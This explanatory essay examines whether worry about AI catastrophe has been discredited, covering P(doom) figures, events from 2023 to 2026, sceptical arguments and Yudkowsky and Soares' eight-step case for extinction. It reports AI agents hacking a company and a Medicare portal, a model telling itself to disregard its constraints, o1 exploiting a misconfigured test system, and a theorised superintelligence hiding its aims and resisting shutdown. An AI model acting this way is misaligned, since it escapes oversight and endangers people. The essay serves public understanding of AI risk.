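# Whether concern about AI catastrophe has been discredited, and what ruling out some outcomes shows about the rest

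## The outcomes in dispute and how the concern has fared since 2023

Concern about AI catastrophe is the worry that advanced artificial intelligence, or people armed with it, could kill millions, take power away from humanity or cause human extinction. Writers on online forums were arguing about it in the 1990s, and it reached a wide public in 2023, after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-4. Most versions of the worry depend on the ideas of superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The argument is that a system with both properties could achieve its aims despite human opposition.

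Some writers think events since 2023 have discredited the concern about AI catastrophe, while others think events have confirmed it. A third group sets human extinction aside but still worries about smaller disasters. The dispute is needlessly hard to follow because people use "doom" for very different outcomes and "discredited" for very different failings.

### A scale of outcomes

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, draw most of the distinctions that the debate needs. With catastrophe added at the mild end, the outcomes run as follows, from least to most severe:

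- Recoverable catastrophe: AI systems, or people using them, kill millions or do comparable damage, and civilisation rebuilds.
- Loss of control: AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot regain it. In the philosophers' version, AI holds political control over humanity but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.
- Loss of autonomy: AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or steer their own destiny.
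- Near-extinction: the human population shrinks drastically over thousands of years.
- Extinction: every human being dies.

Cappelen and colleagues use "existential risk" for the last three and exclude mere loss of control. Many other writers count any permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future as an existential catastrophe. A future in which machines govern kindly but permanently would be survival under the first definition and doom under the second. Cappelen and colleagues say that their choice of terms makes no real difference to their arguments, though doom will be less probable under a stricter definition, which matters a great deal when people compare probability estimates.

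The order is also only rough, because it combines two measures, how many people die and whether the survivors can recover. A plague that kills a billion people but leaves institutions intact ranks as less severe than a permanent transfer of power to machines in which no one dies. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive could reasonably reverse that ranking.

The outcomes also don't each have their own cause. *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, an explainer in the Hindustan Times, divides the fears into AI systems slipping out of control and humans misusing AI, for instance to design viruses. A person could in principle cause extinction by releasing a plague designed by a perfectly obedient AI, so showing that AI will always follow orders would not rule out the worst outcome. AI systems could also slip out of control without killing anybody. Some researchers worry about "enfeeblement",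 a loss of autonomy in which people gradually cede decisions to machines until they can no longer shape or even understand their own future.

### What a P(doom) measures

P(doom) is a person's stated probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have coined the term in a 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong, and it spread beyond AI researchers and their online circles in 2023. People usually quote the figure without stating the outcome, period and conditions that give it meaning.

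Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the study of how to keep AI systems to their intended aims, at Anthropic. He puts the chance that all humans will die within ten years at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", as Axios recalled in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, but that phrase specifies neither an outcome nor a date. His higher number therefore doesn't show that he is more worried than Hubinger. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports that the blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, again without a date.

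The same person can give several estimates of the risk from AI. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of an AI takeover. Quoting the 50% as his estimate of a takeover more than doubles it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for helping to invent modern machine learning, said in 2024 that his own reasoning put the risk above 50%, but that he lowered it to 10–20% to allow for other people's opinions. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he has since told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate", and that he said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it.

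Hubinger, Aaron Scher and a panel consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative all give a figure of about 10%, but for three different things. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence with present methods. He told the broadcaster TVW, in *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), that the median researcher surveyed by the group AI Impacts sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". However, AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked about extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, so its figure also covers futures in which humanity survives under machine rule. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the more than 270 experts on the MIT panel were judging the chance of over a million deaths, or over $100 billion in financial losses, within five years if nobody adds safeguards. Financial losses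 alone could meet that test, even if nobody died.

Some speakers do mean literal human extinction. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, told Scripps News that he was talking about "the last human drawing the last breath" and that he thinks this is the most likely outcome (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*).

### Four meanings of "discredited"

A critic who calls the concern discredited may mean that someone has refuted the argument for it, by showing that a premise is false or that the conclusion does not follow. For example, someone could refute it by showing that no machine can outthink people, or that any machine that can must share human aims.

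The charge may instead be that the concern lacks evidence. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they come to resemble religious arguments. A claim can lack evidence and still be true, and how much the lack counts against it depends on whether the evidence should have appeared by now.

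A prediction can fail only if it gives a date or an observable event, and its failure damages only the beliefs that produced it. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, can fairly be judged this way. As Pinker points out in the last weeks of 2026, its authors called 2027 the single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In one of its two endings, AI systems kill almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. If 2027 and 2030 pass without the predicted events, the timetable will have failed, but this would do much less damage to the claim that a misaligned superintelligence would be deadly whenever it arrived.

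Finally, the concern can lose influence when officials stop listening and attention goes elsewhere. Its influence depends on the audience and can rise or fall while the argument stays the same. The reception of GPT-5 is the clearest example.

### From the 2023 statement to the GPT-5 letdown

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a Statement on AI Risk. In a single sentence, its signatories asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The hundreds of experts and public figures who signed it included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most-cited computer scientists, as well as Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The sentence doesn't give a probability, date or mechanism, which is part of why so many people could sign it. It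 is good evidence that leading researchers took extinction seriously in 2023, but it doesn't show how likely they thought extinction was.

Some critics immediately suspected a public relations effort, or an attempt by large companies to write their own regulation. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the present harms of AI, objected that the people warning of the danger had invested billions in the companies building the technology. Others pointed out that self-driving cars had not arrived on schedule. The signatories' concern still gained influence for a time, and people who shared it helped shape AI policy under President Biden.

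The setback came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Altman had raised expectations by likening the model to a "PhD-level expert" in every subject and saying that it made him feel useless by comparison. Many observers expected a major advance towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do whatever humans can do. The model set benchmark records, but the release had bugs, and many users felt the model was a step backward in daily use. OpenAI also cut off access to all its older models without warning, a decision it soon reversed.

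David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a post in the newsletter Obsolete, introduced interviews that the newsletter's author had conducted for *MIT Technology Review*, published in December 2025. He had spoken to 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, and found them frustrated with policymakers but still committed to their view. Most had slightly pushed back the date when they expected dangerous systems over the previous year, and the researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time."

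Krishnan's claim was about timing, and the interviewees partly conceded it by moving their own dates. Sacks's claim was about the whole account, which the disappointment over GPT-5 is not enough to discredit. Part of that disappointment came from a botched product launch, and the rest showed at most that one model had improved less than its maker had promised. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a leading author on the control of AI, told the interviewer that the case "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made the policy argument that the prospect of AGI within even 30 years would justify a great deal of work now. The concern lost influence in Washington in 2025, although nobody had refuted it.

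Russell's answer puts no date on the danger, so no number of disappointing releases can refute it. That leaves it open to Khlaaf's complaint that nobody can prove or disprove it. Those who hold the view need some other observable sign, such as how AI systems behave when they have a chance to evade their overseers.

Washington seems to have remained focused on issues other than AI catastrophe in early 2026. In March the White House issued a framework for AI legislation that asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans about the technology, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). That list does not include loss of control. Bengio was still warning about it that month, when he told Canada's House of Commons that models able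 to evade human control were "on the horizon".

### September 2026

The quiet ended over the summer, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked into another AI company. More than 1,300 computer scientists then called on the industry to slow down and on the government to step in, as Sanger and Volz recount in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons on X. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post passed 150 million views within days, according to Constantin (2026) in *The AI extinction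 warning that split Silicon Valley*.

Hubinger publicly supported him in a reply. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, estimating the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Much of the coverage omitted two qualifications that Financial Express noted in *‘AI could kill all humans’*: Hubinger was giving his personal view, not Anthropic's official position, and he rated the risk from the models then available as low.

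Coxon and Hubinger also refer to different periods. Coxon's "by the end of the decade" leaves about four years, while Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036. The summary at the head of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* attached Hubinger's probability to "this decade", which makes his claim much stronger because it assigns ten years of risk to four.

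Other insiders came forward. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that in general the more senior they are, the more it concerns them. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, was more careful. He expected that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "we will permanently lose control of it", and that if that happened, "most people could die". Readers rightly took his statement as support for Coxon, but he described mass death as a possible result and did not predict extinction.

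The most prominent rejection by an official came from Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, and was reported in Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026). The fullest account of his reasoning is a Chinese-language article by 杨, *五角大楼高官驳斥Anthropic研究员“AI消灭人类”*. Michael called the warning a doom loop and attributed it to fear of data centres and fear of change. He thought markets, cooperation among companies and regular contact with government could keep the harms in check. He offered an explanation for people's fear and expressed confidence in familiar remedies, but this reasoning does not address whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Asked whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, President Trump replied, "No, I don't have any."

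Scientists were also divided. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an AI takeover is overblown and the biggest danger is centralised control of AI, because AI will mediate what people read and hear. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, doubted that an AI system could turn the design for a lethal virus into a working virus, since assembly depends on sequence, temperature and order, and a single misplaced piece ruins the whole. His objection applies to only one route to extinction. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called the whole idea a story that the AI industry had imposed on everyone else.

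Ball's suspicion had some basis. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and some commentators read Hubinger's post as marketing by fear. Coxon doesn't fit that theory well, since he says he left two months before his shares would have vested. Michael had interests too, because his department was in court against Anthropic and had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers. These facts affect how far to trust each man as a witness, but they can't show whether the danger is real.

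### Where things stood in December 2026

By the end of September 2026, policymakers were again hearing the concern about AI catastrophe. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had complained in the 2025 interviews that AI policy seemed to be getting worse. On September 30, he told a Senate subcommittee that he saw about a 50% chance of AI companies automating their own research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). The same month, the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures such as safety audits.

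The companies went further on 30 November. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building one, by at least six weeks, to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build the next. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones. Reuters reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* that Amodei himself had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). These measures show that the companies take loss of control seriously,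 or want the public to think so, but they are weak evidence of how likely it is.

Prominent sceptics had not changed their views. On 23 November, Pinker published a long essay against the doomsday scenarios, in which he treats AI safety as a separate subject from AI doom.

In Congress, the argument had turned to what a law should contain. Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency on 2 December and promised to reintroduce his bill to ban superintelligence in January. He acknowledged that his critics might be right but said he would still rather take precautions, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* in International Business Times UK. Democrats will control Congress from January, and some Republicans have joined them in proposals to slow development. The bills and drafts in circulation include federal safety standards, independent evaluation of the most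 advanced models, and requirements that companies report incidents or keep a "kill switch". Trump remains hostile to anything that could hinder the industry. On 4 December, the Associated Press found no consensus on which of these ideas could reach a final bill, or on whether federal rules should override state rules.

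## The view that the concern has been discredited

Some scientists and writers think lawmakers are responding to a danger that nobody has properly established. They object that the central claims cannot be tested, that earlier predictions of technological apocalypse failed, and that many of the people warning of the danger profit from doing so. Steven Pinker adds that the idea rests on a confused notion of intelligence.

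### Claims that nobody can test

Heidy Khlaaf's demand for claims that people can prove or disprove is strongest against predictions that leave out how everyone would die. Scripps News contrasted them with Elon Musk's aim of putting people on Mars in five to seven years, which anyone can check by seeing whether SpaceX has a working vehicle and a lander (it has neither). Nate Soares says he is worried about an AI system that could "start from almost nothing" and end up with nuclear weapons of its own, or something more advanced, not one that seizes existing nuclear weapons. Eric Xing calls this sort of appeal to an unfathomable machine "handwaving". He doesn't mind it in conversation, but he thinks legislators need a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences.

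Xing has a point. If the answer to every closed route to extinction is that a superintelligence would find another, then no fact about laboratories or missile silos can count against the claim. The best reply is that people can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the steps. A beginner playing a chess champion can expect to lose without being able to name the moves. But that confidence comes from the champion's record, and no superintelligence has a record. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project has tried to supply the missing steps in two scenarios, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. Their detail makes them easier to check, but each added detail also makes a scenario less likely to come true as written.

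People can sometimes calculate whether something would cause a catastrophe without trying it. In 1945 physicists at Los Alamos asked whether an atomic bomb test might set the atmosphere on fire. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, so the physicists had to work out whether the reaction could sustain itself, and they calculated a satisfactory margin of safety. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) points out that they could trust this answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a machine more capable than its makers would do. Without one, sceptics can't calculate a margin of safety, so if we reject the claim that superintelligence would kill us for lack of proof, we have to reject the claim that it would be safe for the same reason.

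The case for concern also consists of many claims, some much easier to test than others. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments guests made in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They classified each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value, and had two people check the results for a sample of 30 speakers. On existential risk, the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and causal beliefs. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, both find human extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast more capable systems will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

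Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a bug. He argues that mathematical proofs can't make it certain that a program will behave as intended, especially not one that rewrites itself, and that an existential failure allows no second attempt. LeCun answers that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. He expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AI systems, much as a filter blocks spam, and he expects advances to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

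Researchers can now test much of this. They can measure how long rivals take to match a new model, and whether an assistant blocks persuasion by an equally capable system. They can also look for behaviour that developers did not intend. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed new cases of this, including one in which an unreleased model instructed itself to "disregard its normal constraints". Researchers can't safely test the last step, whether people could recover after losing control of a system more capable than themselves, because the test itself could cause a disaster. Yampolskiy's conclusion that nobody can guarantee safety forever also does not show that disaster is likely.

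Pinker made a related complaint in 2023, which Marginal Revolution reproduced that year in *Steven Pinker on existential risk*. He wrote that people who fear AI start with a couple of assumptions and build a chain of abstract reasoning, adding one dubious assumption after another. Long chains of reasoning are fragile because a single false premise can undermine them, but optimists build them too. Koçak and colleagues counted an average of 5.85 premises behind a pessimistic conclusion and 5.47 behind an optimistic one, across all the topics in their collection. About three-quarters of all conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated.

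### A long line of failed apocalypses

Every generation now alive has grown up with predictions that industrial technology was about to destroy civilisation. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists the predicted causes as nuclear war, pollution and the exhaustion of resources, overpopulation, global warming and, most recently, AI. None has yet destroyed civilisation. The essay says that people seem to expect technological apocalypses much more often than they happen, and looks to history to explain why.

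The common remark that people have always feared the end oversimplifies the history. Christian movements before the modern era expected Christ to transform the world into a permanent utopia, which is different from fearing its end. The first decades of industrialisation did not produce such fears either. When Benjamin Franklin watched early hot air balloons, he foresaw war from the air and hoped it would convince rulers of the folly of fighting. In the later nineteenth century some intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industrial civilisation would end with it, but the public took almost no notice.

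According to Palladium, popular fear of a technological apocalypse began abruptly after the First World War, when nearly every commentator in the West started to worry that new weapons would destroy civilisation. T. A. Rickard warned in *Man and Metals* (1932), a book about mining, that humanity might share the fate of Nineveh. Like most of his contemporaries, he named no particular weapon and argued from the general trend towards greater destruction. On this account, fear of AI belongs to a habit about a century old, which one can explain without supposing that any of the fears were true.

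The interwar writers were right to predict a catastrophe, though wrong that it would end civilisation. Within a decade of Rickard's book, the world was fighting a war that killed tens of millions, and some of his contemporaries had foreseen the bombing of cities. A warning can also help to prevent what it predicts, and it then looks like a false alarm. Fear of the next war helped to create the League of Nations and the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the building of warships, but these did not prevent the Second World War, so they are poor evidence that warnings work. A nuclear war could still happen, so that prediction has not failed in the way that a prediction with an expired date has.

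A deeper problem with using the record as evidence about extinction is that nobody would be left to record a prediction that came true, so any list of extinction predictions that a person can read will consist entirely of failures. Idle Words remarks that the existence of a conference audience in 2016 proves the Los Alamos physicists right. It does, but there could have been no audience if they had been wrong.

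Even ignoring this problem, a short list of past dangers is weak evidence. Suppose five dangers each carried either a 10% or a 0.1% chance of extinction. Humanity's chance of surviving all five would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%, in the first case and 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%, in the second, so survival favours the lower figure by only about 1.7 to one. Some philosophers would discount even this evidence, because anyone able to examine the record was bound to find that humanity had survived. Others would treat survival as ordinary evidence. The difficulty is much smaller for disasters that leave survivors. If new technologies regularly brought down civilisations, someone would probably be around to report it, so the lack of such reports is real evidence that they don't.

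Palladium accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate separately. But the history does undermine the inference from widespread fear to real danger. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, makes a similar point in Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*. He calls extinction by AI a "made-up risk" that people believe in mainly because of science fiction, and compares it to an alien landing, though he won't call it impossible. He may be right about where the picture comes from. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers wipe out humanity. But showing that a belief came from fiction does not settle whether it is correct.

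### Warnings from people who gain by them

An essay in the British magazine Prospect argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by presenting its staff as geniuses whose work nobody else can understand. On this view, saying that the technology might kill everyone makes the people who build it seem very important. The linguist Emily Bender objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Journalists treat people inside the industry with awe, whether they promise paradise or extinction, and confine outside critics to a "sceptics box". A BBC interviewer replied "Wow. Oh my god" when Geoffrey Hinton gave his 10% figure.

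Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* gives a harsher version of this view. Most insiders who talk about extinction keep building the technology, and the essay concludes that they want the public to accept AI as inevitable. People would then argue about how to build it and stop asking whether anyone should. The essay allows that the fear may be sincere.

Bender's complaint is fair but limited. Forecasting extinction requires knowledge of pandemics, war and politics, and knowing how to train a language model does not make anyone an authority on those subjects. That is a reason to consult more kinds of experts, who might also be worried.

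A person's statement is evidence to the extent that they would be less likely to make it if it were false. If employees of AI companies would warn of extinction out of self-interest whether or not the danger was real, their warnings should not change a listener's opinion, and so should not make extinction seem less likely.

Some of the warnings also come from people who gave up good jobs. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* lists several who spoke out after leaving Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, from Hinton in 2023 to Mrinank Sharma in 2026. It adds that the worry is very common among AI researchers. A sceptic could answer that resigning brings fame, and that researchers in any field like to think their work matters. But then the theory would explain every warning equally well, which is the fault Khlaaf finds in the other side. Dario Amodei's call in September for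 a slower pace is also evidence against the claim that insiders don't want a slowdown, although he still assumes that companies will build the technology.

Critics of the warnings can have interests of their own, and people worried about AI complain of personal attacks in return. In *AI #189*, Zvi describes a campaign in October 2026 against anyone connected with AI safety. Its main target was effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk. Such attacks do not refute the arguments, which anyone can check regardless of who made them.

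Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of large language models (the technology behind chatbots), has a different complaint. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that the people who wanted to slow AI down ended up speeding it up. He says their insistence that language models would soon change the world gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that the technology was critical to national survival. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who thinks people worried about AI spent years imagining uncontrollable machines and never considered what US government leaders would do once they believed the warnings.

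Marcus's example is a dispute between Anthropic and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. As Marcus tells it, Amodei resisted the use of his company's AI for mass surveillance and for drones with no human in control, and Hegseth turned to Sam Altman, who signed a weaker contract. Marcus suggests that exaggerated claims about AI may have helped make Hegseth so aggressive. He fears that unreliable systems will now cause deaths in war, and that nobody will listen when a truly dangerous system arrives. Zack Korman makes a narrower charge in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026), written after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal. He argues that the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes this ordinary kind of danger worse.

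Marcus and Mock may well be right about the effects, but a warning can be both true and harmful. For example, truthfully shouting that a bank vault is unlocked may attract thieves. Marcus himself wants society to work much harder on AI safety and says that even 10 or 20 years would not be a lot of time.

Mock also claims that the community's predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception". Sceptics have made mistakes too. In the summer of 2025 Marcus could hardly find a field in which language models acted without human intervention, and he saw no evidence that they could outcompete human scientists except at menial work. By October 2026, according to Zvi, OpenAI had released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of about three hours of computing for each. That work is far from menial, though it doesn't make the models scientists in every sense.

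### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

The fullest recent argument about the concern itself began on 20 September 2026, when Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker had been sceptical of such scenarios since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He declined, arguing that debates before an audience reward performance over truth, and set out his objections in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). Alexander replied with his own letter.

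Pinker's main objection is that doom scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power and extrapolate it from animals to dull people, to clever people and then to an omniscient machine. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. In a 2022 exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, he wrote that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the future holds "just better and better gadgets". The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a similar criticism on his site The Technium, comparing the usual picture of intelligence to a volume dial that someone keeps turning up.

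Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass humans. He says his argument needs nothing more philosophical. He accepts that progress will level off eventually but sees no reason for it to stop just below the human level. He also reminds Pinker of their earlier disagreements. In 2022, language models could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to two, and Pinker doubted that larger models would escape such failures. GPT-4 could do it easily. These errors count against Pinker as a forecaster, and he has admitted underestimating language models, but they do not show that his account of intelligence is wrong.

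Alexander's better evidence is statistical. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the general factor, or g. Alexander cites studies that find something similar in rats, primates and birds. For AI, he cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. He also mentions a 2017 spoof by Garfinkel and colleagues, which argues that no machine could ever be larger than a person because things can be tall but thin, or long but low, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person.

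The cruise ship is a good answer to the claim that the comparison makes no sense, but it helps less with the question of what a more intelligent machine could do. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* discusses a favourite analogy of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that the fate of gorillas now depends on what humans do. The essay objects that "smarter" combines several claims: that a system performs well on tests, can learn unfamiliar tasks, has aims of its own, and has abilities that give it power over people who resist. Ruan and colleagues' factor supports the first of these and perhaps part of the second, but it cannot show that a system that scores well on software engineering could also win a war.

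Even if Pinker is right that intelligence is many things, the danger could remain. A machine could overpower people without a single all-purpose ability if it were better than they are at enough of the skills that bring power, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and engineering. It could acquire these one by one. To refute the concern on this ground, a critic would have to identify a necessary ability that machines will not acquire.

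Pinker's best argument is that an intelligent system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, which take time however fast it thinks. This is a serious objection to stories in which a machine works out a perfect weapon in an afternoon. But machines needn't run the experiments alone. Larsen told Scripps News that many people already ask AI systems which experiments to run in their laboratories, and he finds it easy to imagine a much more capable system tricking one of these people. The need for experiments would not make an attack impossible, but it would make one slower and easier to detect, which matters a great deal for defence.

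### Whether a capable machine would want power

Pinker doubts that a machine able to overpower humanity would try to. In an earlier passage, excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he says that takeover stories assume that intelligence implies a will to power, when the two only happen to occur together in humans. On his view, a machine would not come to resent its owner just because it got much better at calculating.

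In the comments under *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, readers objected that Pinker had misunderstood the argument and seemed unfamiliar with two of its basic ideas. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant system could have a trivial or repellent aim. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give systems some of the same subgoals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. Soares relies on the second idea when he says that AI systems could destroy humanity without malice, if they did not care about people and had goals that more computers would help them achieve.

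Pinker is therefore right that intelligence need not include a lust for domination, but his opponents argue instead that a system might seek power as a means to something else. Their argument holds only for systems that persistently pursue goals over long periods, and experiments can test whether AI systems are becoming like that.

Pinker also argues against the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. He says that a system which pursued one goal while oblivious to all others would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent it and give it power. The first claim confuses understanding with caring. A machine could know that people do not want to become paperclips and not care, just as a con artist can understand what his victim wants without caring about it.

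The second half is a prediction about how companies and governments will behave, and Pinker has since weakened it himself. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese account of the open letter, reports that he admitted he had not expected AI companies to release their products so recklessly. He also notes the irony that many of the people driving the race came from the community that had warned of the risks, which is close to Marcus's complaint. If companies have already been more reckless than he expected, he has less reason to be confident that they would never hand power to a badly designed system.

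Alexander and Pinker are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, observes that both think AI is dangerous and want it regulated but not banned. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and recommends careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. He objects to extinction scenarios and to the probabilities people assign to them, which he calls "moods with decimal points".

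### Which arguments could refute the concern

Only Pinker's arguments about the nature of intelligence and motivation could show that the feared outcome won't happen. If machines could never match people in the abilities that bring power, or if capable machines would never act against people, the fear of a hostile takeover would be mistaken. Even then, people could use obedient machines to kill, as Pinker's own worry about bioterrorism implies.

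The objections from testability, failed prophecies and self-interest can only remove reasons to believe in the danger. They should matter most to someone who believes in it because many experts do, or because the warnings are vivid. If all three objections are sound, that person should go back to not knowing whether AI is dangerous, rather than conclude that it is safe. Marcus and Mock's complaint that the warnings are harmful doesn't affect the probability of catastrophe. If they are right, people who believe in the danger should be more careful about what they tell governments and who they make the technology sound irresistible to.

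## The view that milder outcomes can be ruled out and extinction is the default

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that present methods would give a superintelligence aims that nobody chose, and that every outcome milder than extinction would then be very unlikely. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, where Soares is president, and has worked on the subject for more than twenty years. Pinker doubts that anyone would build a machine that sets out to destroy humanity, but Yudkowsky and Soares think someone could build one without intending to.

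### From training to extinction

Their argument has eight steps, four of which exclude a milder outcome:

1. Developers grow AI systems rather than design them. An automatic process adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs score well. Nobody writes the model's aims, and nobody can yet read them reliably from the numbers.
2. Companies keep training models on harder problems. To solve these, a model has to check its work, back up and try another way, so training makes models persistent in pursuing goals.
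3. The goals that emerge will differ from the ones the developers had in mind. Evolution selected our ancestors for seeking energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories.
4. A superintelligence with such goals would achieve more if people couldn't interfere. It would hide its intentions until it could win, and then it would win. This excludes the outcome in which people stop it in time.
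5. More energy and matter help with nearly any goal, so the machine would use the Earth and the Sun. This excludes the outcome in which it ignores people.
6. It could soon build machines that do any work better and more cheaply than people. This excludes the outcome in which it trades with them.
7. It might care about people slightly, but hardly any form of slight concern would lead it to keep them alive and free. This excludes the outcome in which it keeps some of them.
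8. Everyone therefore dies, unless nobody builds the machine.

Steps 1 to 4 lead to the claim that AI takes control, and steps 5 to 7 lead to the claim that everyone then dies. The book's title merges the two claims. Someone who accepted the first claim but rejected the second would expect humans to lose control permanently, with many people still alive.

The conclusion also depends on how people build the machine. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers who understood intelligence well enough could in theory make a machine that does what people mean. They see almost no hope of this with models trained by present methods, particularly while companies are racing.

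### Whether the machine would take control

A review in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. All three are relevant to the first half of the argument.

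Hardly anyone disputes step 1. Yudkowsky supports step 2 with a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1. The computer that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found a misconfigured system, used it to launch a new copy of the target and made the copy print the answer.

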